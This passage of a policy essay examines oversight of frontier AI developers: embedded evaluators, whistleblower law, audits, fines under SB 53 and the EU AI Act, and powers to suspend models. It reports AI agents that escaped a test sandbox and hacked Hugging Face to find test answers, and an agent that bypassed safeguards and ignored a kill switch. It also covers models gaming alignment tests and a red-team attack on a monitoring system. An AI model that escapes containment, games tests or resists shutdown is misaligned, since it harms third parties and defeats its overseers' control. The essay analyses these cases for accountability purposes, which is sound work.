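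ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from the public, but a poor one for keeping it from a government office that could read the full report in confidence and judge whether each removal was necessary. No government office has the right to do that today.

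Money is less of a problem with METR than with Accenture, because METR is funded by donations and takes no fee. However, Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that developers give METR access to their models and free use of them. Bak-Coleman criticises a subtler kind of dependence. Many evaluators get money from donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI catastrophe, and the same people sit on several boards or have worked for the companies. One METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

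These ties do not show that anyone has softened a finding, and METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. They could still affect which questions evaluators ask. If donors worry mostly about loss of control, evaluators may do excellent work on that and very little on, say, discrimination or fraud. Public funding would help correct this imbalance even if every evaluator is honest.

### The assessors at OpenAI

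Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get employee-like access too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will judge the quality of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire is more like a contractor than an auditor, because it will analyse the inner workings of models during training mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

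| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | permanent | no end date announced | four months | six weeks |
| What they can see | any record | most of what the company's risk staff see | selected models, training data and monitoring records | a handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Whom they can question | anyone | employees generally | approved employees; others after telling OpenAI | approved researchers |
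| What they can publish | nothing about a particular bank | risks, incidents and practices, minus narrow redactions | two reports, minus confidential information | findings on released models only, minus non-public information |

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will not see what it found in models that OpenAI uses only in-house.

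The rules on interviews are the most restrictive part. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cancelled a test because the early results were bad. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. It is useful, but a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something will not know whether the claim was as serious as a cancelled test or a minor error, such as a misremembered date.

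The assessors also cannot read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

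Time may be an even tighter limit. METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of the investigators described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Four months is much better than six days, but it is still not long for a team that must first learn how the company works.

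Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a weakness that criminals could exploit, provided there is a fixed deadline. It makes less sense when assessors find that the company broke a promise, because nobody can exploit that finding and the company cannot undo the breach.

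### Which employees the law protects

An assessor who can interview only approved people may never meet an engineer who knows that a report is false. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate.

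Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting problems anonymously. The person who reports a problem gets a monthly update, and the company's directors and officers hear about the reports every quarter. Directors can therefore learn of concerns that executives have ignored, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did before the attack on Hugging Face.

The definition of a protected employee leaves out contractors, unpaid advisers and most of the company's staff. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, so it would probably help a product engineer who found a falsified safety test. It would help much less if the engineer reported something dangerous but legal. A freelance tester is in a weaker position than the engineer, even when doing the same work as a protected employee. SB 1047, which the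 governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and advisers.

SB 53 does not protect employees who talk to journalists or outside evaluators either. Thezvi reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified, but employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs will be careful about what they tell the next assessor. Legislators could reduce that fear by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees may report to.

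The European Union has gone further in some respects. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool that lets anyone professionally connected to a model provider report a breach of the AI Act, anonymously and in any official EU language. The Office can use the tool to ask the person questions without learning who they are. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches, including contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but probably could not rely on European law if an American employer fired them for reporting.

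### Whether rewards bring in reports

Protection from dismissal only returns whistleblowers to where they started, but American financial law also offers them money. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. It received about 3,000 tips in 2012 and nearly 25,000 in 2024. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, but even without those the number had more than tripled. Some of the rise must come from people learning that the programme exists.

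*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees did so more often than either the SEC or the auditors. They revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where a federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in industries that do little business with the government.

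This comparison suggests a large effect, though health care may differ in other ways. For example, a false bill leaves a paper trail that a nurse or clerk can recognise. People might need paying to come forward because they risk their jobs. In 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, the person said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. If California copied the SEC's percentages, the reward would still be small, at most $300,000 for a single violation (30% of the $1 million maximum fine). An engineer who earns $1 million a year makes that in less than four months, and might give up shares worth far more by leaving. A percentage could also tempt people to delay reporting until the problem and the fine had grown. A fixed payment for early reports that prove correct would avoid both difficulties.

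### What an auditor can establish

A statement that a developer "passed its audit" could mean that the developer has a safety framework, that it follows the framework, or that the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

It is easy to check whether the framework exists. Anyone can read the published document, and an auditor with modest access can confirm that the filters it describes are switched on and that the safety committee meets.

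Present methods can often establish whether the company follows it, provided the auditor can see the records and the framework contains definite promises. With thousands of decisions to check, the auditor would take a random sample. Suppose that staff broke the rules in 2% of them. The chance that a sample of 100 decisions would include at least one breach is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If the company broke the rules only once in 10,000 decisions, the same sample would catch it 1% of the time. Sampling can therefore reveal sloppy habits but is likely to miss a single concealed decision, so an employee who saw it being made is most useful in such cases. According to thezvi, none of the assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, although that is what they are best suited to check.

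When a company's threshold is vague, it can be hard even for a reviewer with private access to tell whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low. But although METR had seen the private version of the report and a great deal of internal data, it could say only that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

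Nobody can yet establish that a framework is adequate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can argue about it and eventually agree on standards. The redactions in METR's report conflict with this proposal.

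Auditors can sometimes show that a safeguard is inadequate, as METR did when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. If METR had found nothing, that would have been mild reassurance that the system could withstand an attacker with three weeks, but very little that it could withstand a model running thousands of attempts at once. A law could reasonably require auditors to certify that a company has a framework and follows it. Auditors don't know enough to certify that the safeguards are adequate, so the law should instead require a reasoned opinion on adequacy that includes the evidence and any disagreement within the audit team.

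## Penalties, courts and powers to stop a model

An auditor can report that a developer broke its own safety framework, but only a public authority can punish the developer. In California, the attorney general must sue to obtain a fine, which is at most $1 million per violation of SB 53. Whether the threat of a fine deters a company depends on how much it gains by breaking the law and how likely the state is to find out.

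### How large a penalty has to be

Take the company that is three weeks from releasing a model with strong hacking abilities. If it reports its worst test results, it will have to delay the release, which will cost it $100 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a one in five chance that the state will discover the breach. A company that cares only about money will obey the law if

penalty × chance of discovery > gain from the breach.

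In this case, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million ($100 million ÷ 0.2). The maximum fines look very different when compared with that figure, even for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Average cost per breach, if the authorities discover one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 0.002% | $200,000 |
| SB 53, earlier version | $10 million | 0.02% | $2 million |
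| EU AI Act, fixed amount | €15 million | about 0.03% | €3 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | 3% | $300 million |

The company takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. California would have to prove 500 separate violations to reach the penalty needed to deter the breach. A California Legislature bill analysis records that the penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, but this made little difference to a company of this size. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A 3% fine would deter the breach even if the chance of discovery were as low as one in fifteen. But regulators rarely start with the maximum. If the company expected a tenth of it, the average fine, allowing for the chance of discovery, would fall to $30 million, and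 the company would again gain by keeping quiet.

California came closer to such sums in SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million, which would still have been too small in the example.

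A state can also strengthen deterrence by discovering more breaches. If auditors and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from one in five to four in five, the penalty needed for deterrence would fall from $500 million to $125 million. Conversely, the size of the penalty for reporting a clinical trial late, more than $10,000 a day, hardly mattered because for years the government fined nobody.

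The formula leaves out costs other than the fine. If a court found that a company had lied about its safety tests, the company could lose business customers, and the finding could help victims of an attack to sue. Many breaches are also careless rather than calculated, and a company may correct those as soon as somebody points them out. A $1 million fine might therefore be enough to make a company publish a missing document, but it is far too small to make one give up a valuable release.

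SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents and bans them from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the text in AGORA provides fines only for large developers. The imaginary laboratory that raised $20 billion and has no sales could therefore hide an incident without risking a fine under the Act.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and bans it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies. The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply has no such exception.

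If a company's framework promises 200 hours of hacking tests, and the company stops after 120 but publishes that it did 200, it has broken both the rule to follow its framework and the rule against false statements, and could owe up to $2 million. If its managers had reasonably relied on faulty time sheets, the false statement would probably be excused, but the missing 80 hours would not. This seems fair, because companies would publish as little as they could if they faced a fine for every honest mistake, and the state can still act on the missing tests.

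General consumer-protection law can cover the promises companies make in blog posts, advertisements and voluntary codes, including the many that have nothing to do with catastrophes. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices by any kind of business. A signatory of the White House Accord might face a claim under such a law if it told customers it had all four layers of control when it had only two. The Florida Attorney General's Office has already tried this approach, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 and alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

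A company can reduce its liability under either SB 53 or consumer-protection law by promising less, though SB 53 still requires a large developer to publish something on each of ten topics. Consumer-protection law generally doesn't require companies to disclose anything about safety testing, so a company that never mentions its test environment is harder to accuse of deceiving people about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

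The first serious attempt to use these laws against a frontier developer concerns the attack of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the test began on 9 July, and the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

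State officials reacted within weeks. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported that the state wanted the names of all staff who had raised a safety concern. Those people would make useful witnesses, but employees may be slower to raise concerns if they expect a state to collect their names.

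California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena at the end of the month. His office described it as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. On 29 September a public-interest law group brought a separate case. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to restrain them.

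Bonta sued on 16 November, naming the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he makes two claims:

1. **Unfair competition.** OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents get into other organisations' systems without permission.
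2. **Public nuisance.** OpenAI's testing endangers a considerable number of people, and the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing in this way.

The first claim partly depends on what OpenAI told people. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The claim will be strong if internal messages show that managers knew of those signs. If nobody had noticed them, the state will have to argue that the promise of "constant oversight" was still misleading, which also seems plausible.

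The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so a company could not escape it by saying less. But it is harder to argue, because the attack's main victim was one company and the state has to persuade the court that the danger to everybody else is itself the nuisance. The state's best evidence may be OpenAI's own admission that it lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing. These were not 80 successful attacks, but they make it harder to present the July attack as a freak accident.

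Bonta wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. The penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million customers who relied on a misleading promise. The profits are also hard to estimate because unsafe testing doesn't bring in revenue directly, though a company that skimps on safeguards may release its products sooner.

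OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press, reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The complaint, however, describes that cooperation as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

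OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models that went beyond their test environments. This is a better argument about the remedy than about liability. A common failing is not much of a defence in law, and tugboat owners have been held liable for not carrying a radio even though most other owners didn't carry one. But a court order would make only one company secure its tests, while its competitors could carry on as before until somebody sued them.

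No court has ruled on any of this, but the case suggests that California is willing to act against an industry it depends on. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

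### Why the lawsuit does not rest on SB 53

California's attorney general brought the case under two general laws rather than SB 53, the state's law for frontier developers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which is the simplest explanation for that choice.

This was partly because the bill changed in the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The most likely remaining ground for treating the attack as reportable was deception of the developer, and it is hard to prove that this deception was linked to catastrophic risk.

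Bonta could still have argued that OpenAI broke its framework or lied about following it, though OpenAI could have used the good-faith exception against a charge of making false statements. But he wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, and under SB 53 he can seek only a fine. The Act provides for court orders only to protect whistleblowers. The general laws allow a wider choice of remedies, and SB 53 expressly leaves such laws in place.

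The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the Act's modest scope is a strength because it lets the state base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That was a reasonable argument for caution in 2025. Since July 2026, however, the risk that agents will escape from a test and attack another company has been a demonstrated one, so the same argument now supports a wider definition.

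OpenAI itself seems to accept that the law needs to change. In August, it asked the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend ways of covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents". They were also to advise on independent checks of safety frameworks and on a "kill switch" for shutting down a model in an emergency (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations were due on 16 November, the day Bonta sued, and could lead to a special session of the legislature.

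### Complaints under SB 53

No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made the most detailed public accusations, accusing OpenAI of at least three breaches in 2026. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on reporting by Fortune.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, provides for rating each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The rating determines the safeguards. The Midas Project says OpenAI published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

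OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed these models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the policy's highest level. It says the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older policy has no separate assessment of loss of control, the risk that materialised in July.

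On the reported facts, the Midas Project has the stronger argument. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it made under its published framework and their results. If OpenAI rated Astra for loss of control but left out the rating, the summary looks incomplete, and if it never made the rating, it did not follow the framework. OpenAI's strongest answer is that it never promised in the framework to publish the ratings in that form, and that its system cards contain equivalent information. Harmful manipulation is a weaker example for the Midas Project because much of it would not meet the Act's definition of a catastrophe.

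A court may never settle the question, because only the attorney general can sue for these penalties and he has announced no action on any of the group's complaints. If he won on all three models and the court counted one violation for each, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. He may reasonably prefer to have his lawyers work on the larger case. But SB 53 was written for disputes like this one, and until someone decides it, other companies won't know how closely they have to follow their own frameworks.

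### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Office does not have to win a lawsuit before it acts. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that it gained on 2 August 2026:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information.
2. If these are not enough, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
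3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines support all three. The Commission can also accept a developer's offer to fix a problem and make that offer legally binding, as it does in competition cases. This quickly turns a promise into a duty without requiring the developer to admit that it broke the law.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice for the AI Office, with formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This approach has some merit while the science is unsettled, because engineers may discuss a weakness more freely when the discussion is not the first step towards a fine. It also produced some early information, as OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their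 incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent formal requests in late August about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, in addition to its requests about training-data summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests, and Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission had found their voluntary accounts insufficient. By October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty.

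The Commission may lack the authority to punish anyone for the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, though some lawyers disagree.

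The official's reading may be right, but it leaves developers with no duty under the Act before a test, which is when they need to secure the test environment. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6, which also took part in the attack, because OpenAI had released it as a preview in June. There is also a temporary gap, since models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

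A shortage of staff may limit the AI Office as much as the law does. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office has 145 employees, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety. The Office sent requests about training data alone to more than 30 companies, so these 72 people have little time for each. INPO, by comparison, has about 375 staff for 22 members. The Commission has asked for another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

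Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, thinks the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems right for severe risks. Smaller companies would then have little reason to improve their training-data summaries, but a poor summary does much less damage than an AI agent that escapes human control.

The Commission's record with social media suggests what to expect. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, though Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. Political pressure may slow the Commission down this time. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President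 Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. AI developers will take such threats into account when they estimate their chance of a large fine.

### Powers to stop a model

A fine comes after the damage, so the authorities may want to act earlier against a model that might help to kill people. Their options differ in who decides and what that person needs to know. Medical licensing is a useful comparison, because medical boards have long had to weigh danger to patients against a doctor's right to work.

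| | Who decides | What the authorities must show | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | a breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | the model's availability in the EU |
| Anthropic's draft bill | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | an imminent risk of catastrophe | the model's release or use |
| California's lawsuit | a state judge | a public nuisance or an unfair business practice | whatever conduct the judge forbids |
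| Medical licence | state medical board | misconduct or careless practice | some or all of the doctor's work |

Anthropic's draft sets the strictest conditions for suspending a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, be on the scale of the catastrophes defined in the state laws, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

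Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last rule. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although Congress has passed no AI safety law. The episode is a fair argument for involving a judge, because a government that can shut down a company's main product without one could use that power to punish a critic. It is a weaker argument for requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe, since nobody can yet measure such risks well, and a judge who doubts the evidence will probably leave the model running.

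The FRONTIER Act provides for emergency restrictions on models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable", though he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Suspending a doctor is an easier decision than withdrawing a widely used model. A medical board does not have to prove that a careless doctor's next patient will die, and if it suspends the doctor by mistake, the patients can usually see somebody else. A mistaken order to withdraw the model could interrupt work at thousands of businesses and hospitals on the same day, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before stopping a model that people already rely on. This argument is much weaker for a new model, because customers can keep using the old one while a judge reviews the tests.

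Courts might also copy the medical boards' power to restrict a doctor's work without ending it. A judge could forbid a company to run hacking tests outside a secure environment, or to let agents change their own monitoring systems. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked for a broader order, which would temporarily stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it. Such an order would in effect be a conditional licence, which no American legislature has required OpenAI to hold.

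The EU's power covers only models on the market, which leaves a large gap. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 from sale would not have stopped OpenAI from testing the model's unreleased companion in San Francisco. Recall also works badly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied.

An order to stop a model also achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had to pause training after an agent bypassed several safeguards and did not respond to a kill switch. California's lawmakers could reasonably require developers to test their shutdown procedures regularly with an outsider present.

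### Federal override and developers abroad

Congress could cancel much of what the states have done. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception has had less attention, but it could matter a great deal. For example, if a contract with a federal agency required a company to keep secret all safety incidents involving a certain model, the company could argue that it need not report them to California.

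The Trump administration has tried several times to limit state regulation of AI. It issued an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the greater threat to these laws comes from Congress or from an agency using powers Congress has given it. The Federal Communications Commission has opened an inquiry into overriding state rules. California Attorney General Bonta called the inquiry a "dangerous overreach" in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

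Anthropic's draft would override some state laws too, including California's, although the company wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. After criticism, the company said it would rewrite the clause. Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, because different deadlines in three states create work without making anyone safer. But the public would be worse off if Congress replaced the states' duties with weaker ones.

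The effect of any federal override on the OpenAI case would depend on its wording. A clause that cancelled only state laws written for frontier models would end SB 53 but might leave California's nuisance and unfair competition laws in place, since they apply to every business. If Congress also barred states from using general laws against AI developers, people harmed by a model could lose their strongest state protection.

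These laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. Nothing in SB 53 limits it to American companies, but a developer with no office, staff or bank account in the United States could ignore a $1 million judgment. The EU has more leverage over a company that wants European customers, because it can keep the company's models off the EU market and base a fine on worldwide turnover. Neither California nor the EU has much leverage over a developer that posts its model online for free and sells nothing in the West.

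In such a case the authorities can still act against companies within their jurisdiction, such as the cloud company that rents out the model or the business that builds a product on it. A court could order an American host to stop offering a dangerous foreign model. But most of the duties in SB 53 fall on the developer, which alone has the training records, and a host could not report on tests it had not seen.
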